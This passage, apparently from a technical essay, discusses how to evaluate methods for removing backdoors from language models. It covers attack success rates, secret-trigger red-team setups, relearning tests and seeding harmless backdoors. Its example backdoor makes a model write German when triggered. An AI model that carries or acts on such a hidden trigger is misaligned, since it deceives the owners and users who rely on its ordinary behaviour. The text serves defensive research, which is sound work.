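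Damage can also lower the ASR directly. A backdoor that makes a model write German will stop working if the treatment destroys the model's ability to write German. Evaluators can check for this by asking for the same behavior openly, without the trigger. If the model can't write German on request, the low ASR is weak evidence that the backdoor itself is gone.

### Better tests of removal

The leave-one-family-out test would work for removal methods as well as detectors, provided that the developers fix the strength of the treatment in advance.

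A second team should plant the backdoors and keep the triggers secret from the defenders. TrojAI already separated evaluators from defenders in this way. Beyond trying each trigger once, the second team could vary the trigger's position, search for alternative triggers, ask the model openly for the behavior, and repeat the tests after some ordinary further training. It should also include models without backdoors to measure how much harm the treatment does when there is nothing to remove.

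A treatment that works on backdoors planted in all 20 of 20 independent ways could still fail on up to about 14% of all the ways someone might plant a backdoor, even if those 20 were a random sample.

Relearning tests, modeled on the experiment by Min and colleagues, would help distinguish removal from suppression. Evaluators retrain the treated model on a few triggered examples and count how many it needs before the backdoor works again. They do the same with a model that received the same treatment but never had the backdoor. If the first model needs 10 examples and the second needs 200, the treatment left some trace of the backdoor. If both need about 10, the treatment probably just made the model easy to retrain. Passing this test is good evidence against one kind of remaining trace, though a different trigger might still work.

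All of these tests need the trigger, so they can validate a removal method but can't confirm that it worked on an owner's own model. The owner could get some evidence by planting a few harmless backdoors before treatment and checking whether they survive. This is Mills's fault seeding applied to removal, and it has the same weakness, because the planted backdoors may be easier to remove than the hidden one. They would be more recent, and the replicators found that backdoors with less training behind them were generally less robust. Planting them could also change the hidden backdoor, as it did in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Their disappearance would therefore be only weak evidence that the hidden backdoor is gone, but their survival would be a good reason to try a different treatment.
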